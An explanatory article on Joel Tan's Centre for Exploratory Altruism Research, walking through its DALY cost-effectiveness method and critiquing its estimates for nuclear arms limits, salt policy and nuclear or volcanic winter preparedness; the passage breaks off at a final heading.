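# Joel Tan and CEARCH: comparing the cost-effectiveness of global health, catastrophic risk and AI work

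## Who is Joel Tan, and how does CEARCH choose causes?

Joel Tan is a former Singapore civil servant who founded the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) in 2022 and still runs it. CEARCH works on cause prioritisation. Its researchers estimate how much good extra money would do against problems as different as high blood pressure and nuclear war, and try to steer donors towards the causes where it would do the most. The organisation is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement of donors, researchers and charities who use evidence and arithmetic to decide where help does the most good. People in EA disagree considerably about the answer. Some give to health charities in poor countries, some to animal welfare, and some to work on the risks from advanced AI. The evidence behind these choices differs in both kind and strength, partly because researchers can run a trial of mosquito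 nets but not of a nuclear war.

In an early profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Tan wrote that he had been a civil servant and then a consultant in political, economic and policy research. For most of that career, he took part in EA by giving money to GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a handful of them. In 2014 he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give away a tenth of one's income. He calls this way of taking part "classic EA". Tan jokes that in government, he and his friends signed up for evidence-based policy-making and often ended up doing "policy-based evidence-making". CEARCH's grants depend heavily on his belief that governments in poorer countries are easier to influence because they rely more on outside organisations to develop and carry out policy.

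Tan started CEARCH through the 2022 round of Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that trains people to found charities and gives them seed money. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, a profile covering 2022–23, lists a $100,000 seed grant, $130,000 raised and a team of two. CEARCH receives donations through a fiscal sponsor, a tax-exempt Texas nonprofit, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research* page.

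In its founding post of October 2022, CEARCH argued that EA's main causes had been chosen through historical accident rather than a systematic search. The philosopher Peter Singer cared about animals, and the Future of Humanity Institute happened to influence the early movement in Oxford. CEARCH thought that searching through a thousand or more candidates might turn up a "Cause X" far better than any of the existing ones. One reader objected that EA had been looking for new causes since its beginnings, that prominent members had changed causes, and that many others had done their own comparisons. Tan agreed that plenty of research was going on, but he worried that if a thousand people judged a thousand causes, each by their own method, their results couldn't be compared. One organisation using one method might produce results that could be. He was less sure that anyone could finish such a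 search, given how long even the quick assessments were taking.

### What CEARCH does now

Besides doing research, CEARCH makes grants and advises other donors. AVPN's *CEARCH*, a profile on the site of an Asian funders' network, describes CEARCH's giving as aimed at people in low- and middle-income countries. It advises both American and European effective altruists and more traditional Asian philanthropists. In global health, CEARCH focuses on policy against non-communicable (chronic) diseases such as heart disease and diabetes. It looks for groups that persuade governments to cut the salt in food or tax sugary drinks.

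The sums are small. On the funding site Manifund, Tan reports a $100,000 regranting budget from ACX (the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten), a $150,000 grant to a Philippine organisation working on salt, and $63,000 to a Ghanaian one working to enforce the country's existing tax on sugary drinks. Tan and five other donors pooled their own money for the Ghana grant. An earlier update records $100,000 for a Philippine salt charity, which may or may not be part of the $150,000, so the named grants come to at least $213,000. Advice could influence much larger amounts. Tan mentions grantmakers considering $2 million to $4 million for salt and sugary-drink policy, though they had not committed the money when he wrote. By comparison, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*.

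CEARCH names money moved as its main bottleneck in a 2025 round-up of charity updates by Ambitious Impact, which runs the Charity Entrepreneurship programme. CEARCH plans more outreach to Asian philanthropists and family offices. In the same update, it puts the value of its own research and grantmaking at ten or more times GiveWell's. The earlier Charity Entrepreneurship profile included an internal estimate of 60 times, with a warning not to take such figures literally.

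### One unit for every cause

CEARCH measures impact in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness, so dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. Tan says CEARCH also converts income and other benefits into DALYs, so that a single total covers everything. The total also includes harms. For a soda tax, one harm is the loss of free choice, which CEARCH valued by surveying people on how they weigh it against health.

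CEARCH compares a cause's total in DALYs with GiveWell's top charities. Tan explains that most of the money CEARCH moves comes from EA donors who would otherwise have given to GiveWell, so redirecting a donation does good only if the new cause beats GiveWell. He also regards GiveWell as the gold standard for rigour. He points out that its model of mosquito nets accounts for nets that expire in storage, nets that families never hang, theft, false monitoring, and new nets that go to homes where the old ones still work.

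The GiveWell multiple is the ratio of the two figures. CEARCH's founding post valued vaccine development against fungal disease at 1,104 DALYs per $100,000, about 1.7 times a GiveWell top charity. That implies roughly 650 DALYs per $100,000 for the top charity, or a little over $150 per DALY. CEARCH's later *Deep Report on Effective Giving in Asia* (2026) equates 8,106 DALYs per $100,000 with about ten times GiveWell, which implies a benchmark nearer 800. Multiples from different years are therefore not quite comparable, and the DALY figures are safer to compare.

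The basic formula has two parts:

DALYs averted per $100,000 = size of the problem in DALYs × share of the problem that $100,000 solves

In an invented example, a disease affects 100,000 people at any one time and takes half a year of healthy life from each of them every year, a loss of 50,000 DALYs annually. Without intervention it would last ten years, for a total burden of 500,000 DALYs. A $500,000 campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law that would remove a fifth of that burden. In expectation, the campaign removes 2% of the burden, or 0.4% per $100,000. That is 2,000 DALYs per $100,000, about three times GiveWell on the 2022 yardstick. If the chance of winning the law were 40% and everything else stayed the same, the result would be 8,000 DALYs per $100,000, about twelve times GiveWell.

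The founding post breaks the first part down further. CEARCH calls the result marginal expected value (MEV) and writes it as

MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)

Tractability, t, is the share of the problem solved per unit of money. The sum runs over every benefit and cost. For each one, p is the probability that it happens, m is its moral weight per person affected (half a DALY a year in the example), s is the number of people affected at any one time, and c is how long the effect lasts. The probability is 1 for a disease that already exists and tiny for an asteroid strike, where much of the argument is about its exact value.

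EA researchers have long judged causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). CEARCH's version has no separate term for neglectedness, but accounts for it in c, because a problem that others are already solving will not last long, and in t, because the first dollars usually achieve more than later ones. The term c also accounts for problems that fade without charity, as when economic growth improves sanitation and infections decline. This favours chronic disease in Tan's comparisons, because he expects the burden of infectious disease in poor countries to shrink as they get richer, and the burden of high blood pressure and diabetes to grow.

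### From 400 candidates to a recommendation

By June 2023 the list of candidate causes had grown to about 400. CEARCH's *Longlist of Causes* describes how the team built it. They started from another EA researcher's list, and consulted and surveyed organisations inside and outside the movement. They also took good and bad outcomes from large databases, such as the Global Burden of Disease and the World Database of Happiness, and looked for what causes them. In addition, they ran a month-long contest, with $300 for the best new cause and $700 for the best new way of finding causes.

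The list sorts problems at three levels. The broadest level has four domains: near-term human welfare, long-term human welfare, animal welfare, and the improvement of effective altruism itself. Domains contain cause areas, such as global health or political reform, which in turn contain causes, such as malaria or vitamin A deficiency. CEARCH admits that the boundaries are fairly arbitrary. The list has overlapping entries for air pollution in general, outdoor air pollution, and soot inside the home, partly because CEARCH lacked time to tidy it up. The overlap can also be useful, since a broad entry may reveal a measure that solves several problems at once, while a narrow one may reveal something cheap and well targeted. In practice, CEARCH scores the best intervention it can find within a cause.

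CEARCH left animal causes off the list because it had no good moral weights for them, meaning no trustworthy way to compare an animal's welfare with a human's. Tan has since made such comparisons for internal use, but has declined to publish them because he thinks they rest too much on subjective input to help anyone else.

From the longlist a cause can go through three rounds of research, which the founding post lays out:

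- A shallow report takes one week and rests on desk research alone.
- An intermediate report takes two weeks and adds interviews with experts.
- A deep report takes four weeks, with more desk research and interviews, and CEARCH may also commission surveys and quantitative modelling.

A cause advances to the next round only if CEARCH estimates that its cost-effectiveness is at least ten times GiveWell's. This margin allows for CEARCH's looser discounting.

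These weeks count only working time, so the research takes longer in calendar time. The shallow report on hypertension appeared in November 2022, the intermediate one in April 2023 and the deep one that August. Diabetes took about as long, from January to October 2023.

The report on Asian giving shows how a deep round can change an estimate. It concerns efforts to persuade people in richer East Asian countries to take the same 10% pledge that Tan took. Using Giving What We Can's data, CEARCH first valued an average pledge at $20,000 in donations to GiveWell. After a literature review, expert interviews and a survey of charities, it cut the figure for an Asian pledge to $14,000, mostly because it expects Asian pledgers to care less about effectiveness and to be less likely to follow through. Tan also applied a discount for bias, because CEARCH itself works on Asian giving. CEARCH still estimated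 that the cause was about ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell and recommended it, although the experts it consulted were pessimistic.

Tan's early doubt about feasibility looks justified. Spending one week on each of 400 causes would take one researcher about eight years, before any intermediate reports. CEARCH researched 17 causes in 2022–23. Somebody has to choose which causes to research, and the formula can't guide that choice because its inputs come from the research itself. CEARCH chose its first three causes (nuclear war, fungal disease and asteroids) purely out of interest. The team had guessed that fungal disease would rank first and asteroids last, but asteroids ranked first, and none of the three came close to the bar. CEARCH took this as slight evidence against choosing by intuition, which is fair, but some reliance on intuition is hard to avoid with 400 candidates and a tiny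 staff.

### Why early estimates run high

Tan expects promising early estimates to fall under closer study, partly from experience and partly because of a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Rough estimates contain errors, so someone who picks the highest ones will select some causes that really are good and some whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 causes are all exactly as cost-effective as GiveWell, but a week of desk research is noisy enough to put five of them at ten times GiveWell by luck. Only those five go forward. When someone studies them afresh, the same errors are unlikely to recur, so the estimates fall back towards GiveWell's level.

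In the longlist contest, one reader proposed campaigns against slavery in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and, after what he called two minutes of Googling, estimated their cost at $3 per DALY. By the 2022 benchmark, that is about 50 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness. The idea may well be good, but such a quick calculation leaves no time to find the problems that would lower its estimated cost-effectiveness.

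Repeating the research corrects for the curse only where later rounds replace the earlier guesses. If a deep report keeps the shallow report's most favorable assumption, the error survives all three rounds. Estimates can also be too low. CEARCH's intermediate report on type 2 diabetes estimated that advocacy for policies such as soda taxes would avert 11,036 DALYs per $100,000, and the deep report's estimate was about seven times higher. Under these rules, a cause whose first estimate is too low by chance may not be researched further. If the fungal disease estimate had been too low by the same factor, the true figure would have been above the threshold.

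In a 2026 report, Charity Entrepreneurship gave an outside estimate of the soda tax's cost-effectiveness. It modelled ten countries and found an average cost of $185 per DALY averted, with a range from $32 to $513. The report also cites CEARCH's figure of $2.91, for a cause that had passed all three of CEARCH's rounds. Some of the gap may come from the choice of countries and from what each model counts as a cost. Still, CEARCH's figure is about 1/64 of the average and 1/11 of the lowest country estimate.

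## How did CEARCH's nuclear arms model reach 5,000 times GiveWell?

CEARCH's highest cost-effectiveness estimate, at least up to 2025, is for lobbying to limit nuclear arsenals. In *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, Tan (2023) considered a campaign to persuade the United States, Russia and China to keep no more than 350 warheads each, about the size of China's arsenal at the time. He estimated that it would avert 3,341,695 DALYs per $100,000, roughly 5,000 times as many as a GiveWell top charity. Tan had low confidence in the result because it came from a shallow report.

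The estimate follows CEARCH's usual formula, the size of the problem times the share that $100,000 would solve.

### What is at stake

Tan averaged the deaths from three possible wars (NATO against Russia, the US against China, and India against Pakistan), weighting each by its likelihood. In the average war, the bombs kill 99.5 million people directly. Another 3.12 billion starve in the nuclear winter that follows, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Famine therefore accounts for 97% of the 3.22 billion deaths, but the evidence on it is thin. Tan found no direct estimate of famine deaths for a war between the US and China, so he scaled the NATO–Russia figure of 5.45 billion by urban population density and the number of warheads. Vasco Grilo, who commented repeatedly on the report, disputed that figure, having estimated about 2.4 billion for a NATO–Russia war himself.

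Each death counts as 29.3 DALYs, because the typical victim is about halfway through a healthy life of 64 years and Tan makes small adjustments for age.

Tan puts the chance of a full nuclear war at 0.6% a year. This is a weighted average of five figures, including a historical frequency of 1.4%, two expert surveys, and a forecast by "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). Later forecasts are mostly lower. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reported that experts gave a median 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and superforecasters 1%, which is about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of nuclear war in the next century at 20–50%, or 0.2–0.7% a year. These sources don't all define the event in the same way, but Tan's figure is towards the high end. Even the lowest estimate would reduce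 his result only about thirteenfold.

The main calculation is then

3.22 billion deaths × 29.3 DALYs × 52 years × 0.64% a year ≈ 31 billion DALYs

Tan prints 0.6%, but his totals imply 0.64%. Injuries add 0.2 billion DALYs and lost income adds 7.35 billion, for a total of 38.8 billion. Tan estimates the lost income from the economic damage that high blood pressure, diabetes and heart disease cause per DALY. That ratio may not hold for a war that kills billions, but lost income is only about a fifth of the total.

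Tan also subtracts the expected harm from additional conventional wars, since nuclear weapons may deter them. He takes the average conflict of the past century, which killed 311,000 people, and estimates that nuclear weapons reduce the yearly chance of such a war by 0.03%. This harm is less than 0.001% of the benefit. A conventional war between great powers would probably be much worse than the average conflict, but even if the harm were a thousand times greater, it would offset less than 1% of the benefit.

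### Where the 52 years come from

A treaty would reduce the danger in every year that it held. Tan adds up those years in units of a "baseline year", meaning a year with the population and ages of 2024. Later years count for less, and Tan applies four yearly discounts:

- 2% for the chance that governments abandon the treaty, based on how often the US and Russia have abandoned earlier ones.
- 0.4% for ageing, because older victims lose fewer healthy years.
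- 0.06% for extinction, because a treaty can't save people whom an earlier war has already killed. This is a tenth of the yearly chance of nuclear war, and Tan leaves out other dangers, including AI.
- 0.1% for general uncertainty, to cover whatever might end the benefit for reasons that nobody can yet identify.

Together these come to 2.56% a year. With a constant population, the total benefit would be about 39 times the 2024 benefit (1 ÷ 0.0256). Population growth increases this total. By 2074, for example, the discounts reduce a year's benefit to about 27% of its 2024 value. The United Nations projects roughly a quarter more people by then, which raises that to about 35%. Tan uses the UN projections up to 2100 and assumes a decline of 0.76% a year afterwards.

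Applying the printed rates to those projections gives about 44 years, not 52. Rounding probably explains the gap, because a treaty discount of 1.6% rounds to 2% and would give 52 years.

The treaty discount matters most, and 2% may be too low. Tan counted treaties that governments abandoned, but treaties also expire. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that when the New START treaty expired in February 2026, American and Russian strategic weapons would be free of treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Both countries could double their deployed forces within a few years. If the right discount were 5%, the benefit would last about 20 years and the final result would fall by more than half.

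The extinction discount looks too high, though this hardly affects the total. A 0.06% annual chance of total annihilation adds up to nearly 6% over a century, whereas 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%.

Tan made no adjustment for growing or shrinking stockpiles because he found no statistically significant trend between 1945 and 2022. Grilo objected that a trend can matter even if it isn't statistically significant, and recommended using forecasts instead. He calculated that the average stockpile up to 2100 would be 84% of its 2019 level, and agreed that the difference was minor.

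### Present people and possible people

The 29.3 DALYs cover only the victim's own lost years. Tan takes a person-affecting view, which counts people who are alive now or will be born in any case, but not people who would exist only because the campaign succeeded. The totalist view counts every life that an action adds, so saving someone also adds their descendants. Tan estimates that each averted death then leads to 6.4 lives, which makes the campaign 6.4 times as valuable, assuming that survivors don't have extra children to make up for the dead. He doubts that this changes the ranking of causes, because people saved from malaria also have descendants, and probably more of them, since birth rates are higher today than they will be in a century.

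David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters at the nonprofit ALLFED, replied that the multiplier is so small only because Tan assumes the yearly risk of extinction never falls. Denkenberger expects the risk to drop dramatically if humanity survives the next few centuries and starts settling the galaxy. He roughly estimates that even a 1% chance of such a future means about 10^33 future human lives. Tan answered that he had tested falling discount rates and found little effect, partly because the constant uncertainty discount greatly reduces the value of the far future.

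Tan is right on the arithmetic, but only because his discount already rules out most of what Denkenberger cares about. At 0.1% a year, a benefit 10,000 years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as it would today, and one a million years away counts for practically nothing. Discounting slightly each year for doubt seems reasonable over a century, but applying the same rate forever is much harder to justify.

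### How likely is a treaty?

Tan estimates that if all three countries accepted the limit, the expected harm from nuclear war would fall by 48%. It wouldn't fall further, partly because the limit does nothing about a war between India and Pakistan. He assumes harm is proportional to the number of warheads. In an earlier report, he assumed that each extra warhead does less damage than the last, because attackers hit the largest cities first. The earlier assumption seems more realistic, and would lower the 48% estimate.

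Tan starts estimating the campaign's chance of success with an outside view, a probability taken from the record of similar cases. He divides the number of years in which the US and Russia signed nuclear arms treaties by the number they spent negotiating. He does the same for the conventions on chemical weapons (negotiated from 1981, signed in 1993) and biological weapons (negotiated from 1969, signed in 1972). He then gives the nuclear record the most weight and gets 17%.

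This figure is a poor guide to the campaign's chances. It is a yearly rate, and Tan budgets for ten years of lobbying. At 17% a year, the campaign would have an 84% chance of success over that time, which is not believable for a small outside group. The record also covers governments that had already decided to negotiate. Tan makes much the same objection, that governments start talks when the politics are favourable, whereas lobbyists would first have to persuade them.

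His inside view, which builds up the probability from the separate steps, is far more pessimistic. He starts with at most a 10% chance for any policy campaign, then cuts it to 1% because all three powers see nuclear weapons as useful. He lowers it further for each country because Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons after its losses in Ukraine, China dislikes the transparency that arms control requires, and America's allies in eastern Europe could see talks with Moscow as a sign of weakness. That leaves the US with a 0.7% chance of agreeing, China with 0.3% and Russia with 0.1%. The chance that all three agree is the product, 0.0000021%, or about one in 48 million.

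Tan trusts the inside view more and arrives at 1.5%. Giving it ten times the weight of the outside view reproduces his figure:

(1/11 × 17%) + (10/11 × 0.0000021%) ≈ 1.5%

The second term adds almost nothing, so the 1.5% is essentially the outside view divided by eleven. It would still be 1.5% if the pessimistic estimate were a billion times smaller.

The $17.6 million cost is the average of two guesses. One is about $20.1 million, based on ten years of spending by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The other is $15 million, for a new charity with ten staff in each country for ten years at $50,000 per person per year. Existing spending offers a rough check on whether a 1.5% chance of success at that cost is plausible. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on nuclear risk at around $30 million a year, or $300 million over a decade. If all of it went to campaigns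 like this one, and each had an independent 1.5% chance, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one succeeded, which seems optimistic.

### A missing factor of two

The printed figures don't quite produce the headline. There are 176 lots of $100,000 in $17.6 million, so the share of the problem that each lot solves should be

1.5% × 48% ÷ 176 ≈ 0.00004

Tan gives 0.00009. CEARCH's linked spreadsheet, *Marginal Expected Value of Lobbying for Arsenal Limitation to Mitigate Nuclear War*, has a summary sheet with the same final 3,341,695 DALYs, a GiveWell benchmark of 637 and a ratio of 5,247. The summary sheet doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the final calculation left out the 48%, since 1.5% ÷ 176 is about 0.00009. With the 48% included, the campaign would avert about 1.6 million DALYs per $100,000, around 2,500 times GiveWell.

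Halving the result is a small correction compared with the doubts about the 1.5%.

### Why abolition scored so much lower

In October 2022, Tan had estimated that lobbying to abolish nuclear weapons would avert 248 DALYs per $100,000, 40% as many as GiveWell. Four months later, his estimate for arms limits was about 13,000 times higher.

The estimated cost-effectiveness rose even though the DALYs at stake fell about fivefold between the two reports. The fall came mainly from the treaty discount. In the earlier report, on abolition, Tan had put the yearly chance of reversal at only 0.1%, because no country that gave up its nuclear weapons has built them again. His discounts in that report totalled 0.27% a year, so the benefit lasted about 370 years, compared with 52 in the later one.

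His estimated chance of success, however, rose from 0.000016% to 1.5%, a factor of about 94,000. Some increase makes sense, because Washington and Moscow have signed many arms limits, while only South Africa and three former Soviet republics have given up nuclear weapons, all in unusual circumstances. Just after the second report came out, Tan wrote a Forum post, *What does Putin's suspension of a nuclear treaty today mean*, in which he called abolition "a pipe dream" but said that limits make a real difference. He also worried that Russia's suspension of New START would make further reductions less likely.

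But Tan had also changed his evidence. In 2022 he gave nearly all the weight in his outside view to ICAN, which has won a Nobel Peace Prize but hasn't persuaded any nuclear power to disarm, a success rate of zero. In 2023 he used ICAN's budget to estimate the cost of a campaign, but didn't use its record to estimate the chance of success. ICAN's record isn't a perfect comparison, because it seeks to abolish nuclear weapons rather than limit them, but ICAN is an outside campaign, unlike the treaty negotiations.

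### Which average?

Commenting under the report, Denkenberger objected mainly to how Tan combined 17% with 0.0000021%. An ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds the numbers and divides, so the largest one dominates. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which in effect averages their orders of magnitude. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Denkenberger thought the geometric mean was more appropriate for numbers so far apart. It gives a 0.006% chance of success with equal weights, and roughly 0.00001% with Tan's heavier weight on the inside view. With that weighting, Denkenberger expected the campaign to be much less cost-effective than GiveWell. Grilo later calculated its cost-effectiveness as 3.12% of GiveWell's.

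The table compares the possible blends. The last column includes the 48%.

| Blend of the two views | Chance of success | Multiple of GiveWell, Tan's method | Multiple of GiveWell, with the 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view alone | 17% | 59,000 | 28,000 |
| Arithmetic mean, Tan's weights | 1.5% | 5,247 | 2,500 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.006% | 21 | 10 |
| Geometric mean, Tan's weights | 0.000009% | 0.03 | 0.015 |
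| Inside view alone | 0.0000021% | 0.007 | 0.0035 |

The arithmetic mean, about 1.5%, would be the right estimate of the campaign's chance of success if the outside view had a one-in-eleven chance of being right and the inside view had a ten-in-eleven chance. But this reasoning requires 17% to be a plausible value for the true chance, and Tan had already explained why it is too high.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one absurdly low number can drag it down. Tan's 0.6% yearly probability of nuclear war combines five figures, including his own inside view of 0.00003%. He began that estimate with the chance that two randomly chosen countries go to war, which treats India and Pakistan as no more likely to fight than Bolivia and Laos. This low figure has a modest effect on the arithmetic mean, but a geometric mean with the same weights would give about 0.03% a year instead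 of 0.6%, largely because of that one bad assumption.

Tan's inside-view estimate of the treaty's chances may also be too low. Denkenberger pointed out that the three governments' decisions are probably correlated, which would make agreement by all three more likely, and that even one country's cuts would reduce the damage. Tan's percentage for each country is supposed to assume that the other two have agreed. If so, 0.1% is a very low chance of Russia accepting a limit that both of its rivals have accepted. Suppose instead (the numbers are invented) that the US has a 0.7% chance of agreeing, and that Russia and China then each have a 50% chance of following. The chance of a treaty is then about 0.18%, more than 80,000 times Tan's inside view, and the campaign is nearly 300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell even with the 48% included.

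Tan called the result robust because his estimate of tractability could fall a thousandfold and still leave the campaign "comfortably" ahead of GiveWell. The arithmetic roughly holds, since a thousandth of 5,247 is about 5, or 2.5 with the 48% included, but either figure would miss CEARCH's tenfold threshold. A thousandfold margin is also small here, because the two views that Tan blended differ by a factor of eight million.

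Tan told Denkenberger in 2023 that the choice of mean was a good point to raise and that he was still thinking about it. By March 2024 he favoured geometric means where estimates differ because of their methods, and arithmetic means where they reflect real differences, such as an intervention that affects some people more than others. The treaty estimate seems to be a clear case of differing methods. In the same reply he called the report out of date.

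In May 2025 Grilo asked whether an intermediate report was coming, and Tan said that CEARCH had dropped the idea about two years earlier and now considered food policies for a nuclear winter more promising. He couldn't remember the precise reason, but mentioned concerns about tractability, a suspicion that the estimate might fall by "a couple of magnitudes", and its sensitivity to small changes in method. A hundredfold fall would still leave the corrected estimate at about 25 times GiveWell, above the threshold. The sensitivity is a better reason to stop, because switching between the two kinds of mean, with the same weights, changes the result by a factor of about 170,000.

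## How do catastrophic risks compare with global health in CEARCH's estimates?

CEARCH's estimates for catastrophic risks fall in the same range as those for health, except for the extreme figure for nuclear arms limits. The table lists some of these estimates.

| Problem | Type | Round of research | DALYs averted per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (arms limits) | Catastrophe | Shallow | 3,341,695 |
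| Type 2 diabetes | Health | Deep | 35,135 |
| Nuclear and volcanic winter | Catastrophe | Deep | 24,237 |
| Hypertension | Health | Deep | 23,168 |
| Coronary heart disease | Health | Shallow | 18,503 |
| Low physical activity | Health | Intermediate | 12,065 |
| Pandemics (protective equipment) | Catastrophe | Shallow | 2,162 |
| Asteroids | Catastrophe | Shallow | 1,352 |
| Fungal disease | Health | Shallow | 1,104 |
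| Nuclear war (abolition) | Catastrophe | Shallow | 248 |
| Access to mental health drugs | Health | Shallow | 28 |

Scores differ greatly within each group. Diabetes policy scores over a thousand times as high as access to mental health drugs, and preparing for a nuclear or volcanic winter scores about a hundred times as high as lobbying for nuclear abolition. CEARCH recommends the three causes in the table that reached the deep round, all of which involve persuading governments. Tan (2023) explains in *Deep Report on Hypertension* that a policy can reach a whole country and that the government pays for most of it.

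Salt policy (against hypertension) and winter policy have almost the same estimate, but the evidence behind them is very different.

### Salt policy, from 300 times GiveWell to 30

Tan estimates that hypertension (high blood pressure) caused 231 million DALYs worldwide in 2024. Eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (Tan, 2022) began with a single policy, a tax on food with more than the recommended amount of salt. Tan warned that more research might cut his cost-effectiveness estimate by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and it has since fallen by a factor of about eight.

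| | Shallow, 2022 | Intermediate, 2023 | Deep, October 2023 | Deep, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs averted per $100,000 | 190,927 | 49,419 | 36,620 | 23,168 |
| Campaign's chance of success | 13% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Cut in daily sodium per person, if the policies pass | 67 mg | 951 mg | 414 mg | 414 mg |

In CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Hypertension*, Tan attributes the first fall mainly to cost, because he now expected a campaign to take three years in each country rather than one. He also lowered the chance of success and subtracted the benefits that governments would have produced on their own. Other changes raised the estimate. Campaigners would now ask for five policies together: the tax, limits on salt in manufactured food, healthier menus in places like schools and hospitals, public education, and front-of-packet labels. A new projection also nearly doubled the total burden,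 from 12.8 billion to 25.1 billion DALYs.

In the deep round, Tan cut the expected effect of the five policies by more than half but became more hopeful about getting them passed. He also targeted the campaign at the most promising countries instead of an average one, which he thought would raise cost-effectiveness by around 300%. Without that change, the October 2023 figure would have been about 9,000 DALYs. The estimate for the original idea therefore fell more than the headline figures show, because better targeting made up part of the loss.

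The medical evidence is fairly good. Tan relies on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and CEARCH commissioned an epidemiologist to model the effect on disease. In that model, cutting everyone's sodium by 100 mg a day would reduce the burden of hypertension by 0.1%. At that rate, adopting all five policies worldwide would remove only about 0.4% of the burden, but that is nearly a million DALYs a year.

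The 9% chance of success is less certain, though it draws on past campaigns on salt and sugar. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, later asked CEARCH to evaluate two large charities that work on salt, and CEARCH put their success rate at about 10%. Donors can also see within a few years whether a government has acted.

The cost estimates are more doubtful. One reader of the intermediate report noticed that Tan had taken a cost figure from accounts for a Covid project, not salt, at the charity Resolve to Save Lives. She also thought he had left out what governments and food companies would spend. Tan welcomed the correction about the accounts but said he had included government spending, at $0.03 per person per year for most of the policies. He valued a government's dollar much less than a donor's, which might otherwise have gone to GiveWell. He didn't address the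 companies' costs.

Tan wrote in 2022 that without this discount, salt policy would be roughly ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell, rather than 300 times. If the latest estimate depends on the discount as heavily, removing it would leave salt policy only about as cost-effective as GiveWell.

### Preparing for a nuclear or volcanic winter

Large volcanic eruptions can dim the sun and ruin harvests, much as a nuclear war could. In CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, Stan Pinsent estimates that each year there is about a 1 in 400 chance of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C. Volcanoes account for most of the risk. Most of the expected harm comes from mild and moderate cooling, between 1°C and 4°C, when governments could still prevent much of the famine. They would need to keep trading food, get it to people who couldn't afford it, reduce waste, and feed people the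 crops that now go to animals.

Pinsent proposes spending about $1 million to persuade governments to prepare. A breakthrough might be a national response plan, an assessment of risks to the food supply, or public money for research into foods that could replace failed crops. He expects the campaign to avert 6,000 deaths, or about 24,000 DALYs per $100,000 once he includes illness and economic losses. That is about 30 times GiveWell. Figures that Grilo quoted from the model when he reviewed it reproduce the result:

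11.3 million DALYs a year × 25 years × 24.2% × 0.353% ÷ 10 ≈ 24,000 DALYs

The 11.3 million DALYs are the expected yearly harm from cooling events, averaged over years with and without one. The benefit lasts the equivalent of 25 years, partly because Pinsent expects food supplies to become more secure even without the campaign. The campaign has a 24.2% chance of a breakthrough, which would reduce the harm by 0.353%. The last step divides by ten because $1 million is ten times $100,000.

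The 6,000 deaths are an average over very unequal outcomes. At a yearly risk of 1 in 400, there is about a 6% chance that the catastrophe happens during the 25 years the benefit lasts. Multiplying by the 24.2% gives roughly a 1.5% chance that the campaign saves anyone, in which case it saves about 400,000 people. A salt campaign will probably fail too, but if it succeeds, people will certainly benefit.

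Pinsent based the 24.2% mostly on a survey of seven experts. Grilo objected that experts tend to overrate work in their own area. Pinsent agreed this was likely, but said that only two of the seven worked on food resilience, and that their average was 30%, not much above the group's 24%. He acknowledged there is little evidence on how much a breakthrough would help.

### How deadly, and how likely?

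The result also depends heavily on the assumed death toll from a mild cooling event. For cooling of 1°C to 2.65°C, Pinsent assumes an 80% chance that nobody dies, an 18% chance that the food trade stops and 3% of humanity dies, and a 2% chance that governments also fail to adapt and 6% dies. The average is about 0.6% of humanity, or some 50 million people.

Grilo tested this against the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, which cooled cropland by about 1°C. He calculated that Pinsent's assumptions imply that it killed about 2.6% of the world's population. His own estimate for Europe was 0.2%, even after a large allowance for unrecorded deaths. Pinsent answered that a famine across Asia and Africa could have gone unnoticed in 1815, and that few people then depended on imported food. Today, panicked export bans could be catastrophic for importers. Pinsent is probably right that 1815 is a poor guide,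 but without it little supports the one-in-five chance that trade stops, and all the deaths from mild cooling in his model depend on that chance.

Denkenberger thinks Pinsent's estimate is too low, because Pinsent considers nuclear winter a smaller risk than volcanic winter, while most analysts think the opposite. Pinsent puts the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations in the US, Russia or China at 0.1% a year. ALLFED, where Denkenberger works, pointed to published estimates of nuclear conflict that could be as high as 1%. Pinsent replied that some forecasts cover a wider range of wars than his. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of a war with 100 detonations anywhere, and most of the experts he spoke to saw India and Pakistan as one of the main threats.

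The amount of soot affects cooling more than the number of bombs does, according to Pinsent. In three-quarters of his simulated wars, cooling didn't exceed 0.66°C. This 75th-percentile figure rose to 1.24°C when he counted only wars with more than 1,000 detonations, and to 3°C when he made a more pessimistic assumption about soot.

Tan and Pinsent also used different assumptions. The yearly chance of nuclear war in Tan's report on arms limits was six times Pinsent's, although it also covered a war between India and Pakistan. Still, arms limits would score much lower on Pinsent's assumptions, and winter policy would score higher on Tan's, so part of the gap between the two interventions in the table comes from who built the model.

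Grilo's corrections, which include a guess that further scrutiny would cut the estimate to a third, leave winter policy about four times as cost-effective as GiveWell. He added that Pinsent's estimate had already fallen by about 90% during his review.

### Why 30 times GiveWell isn't literal

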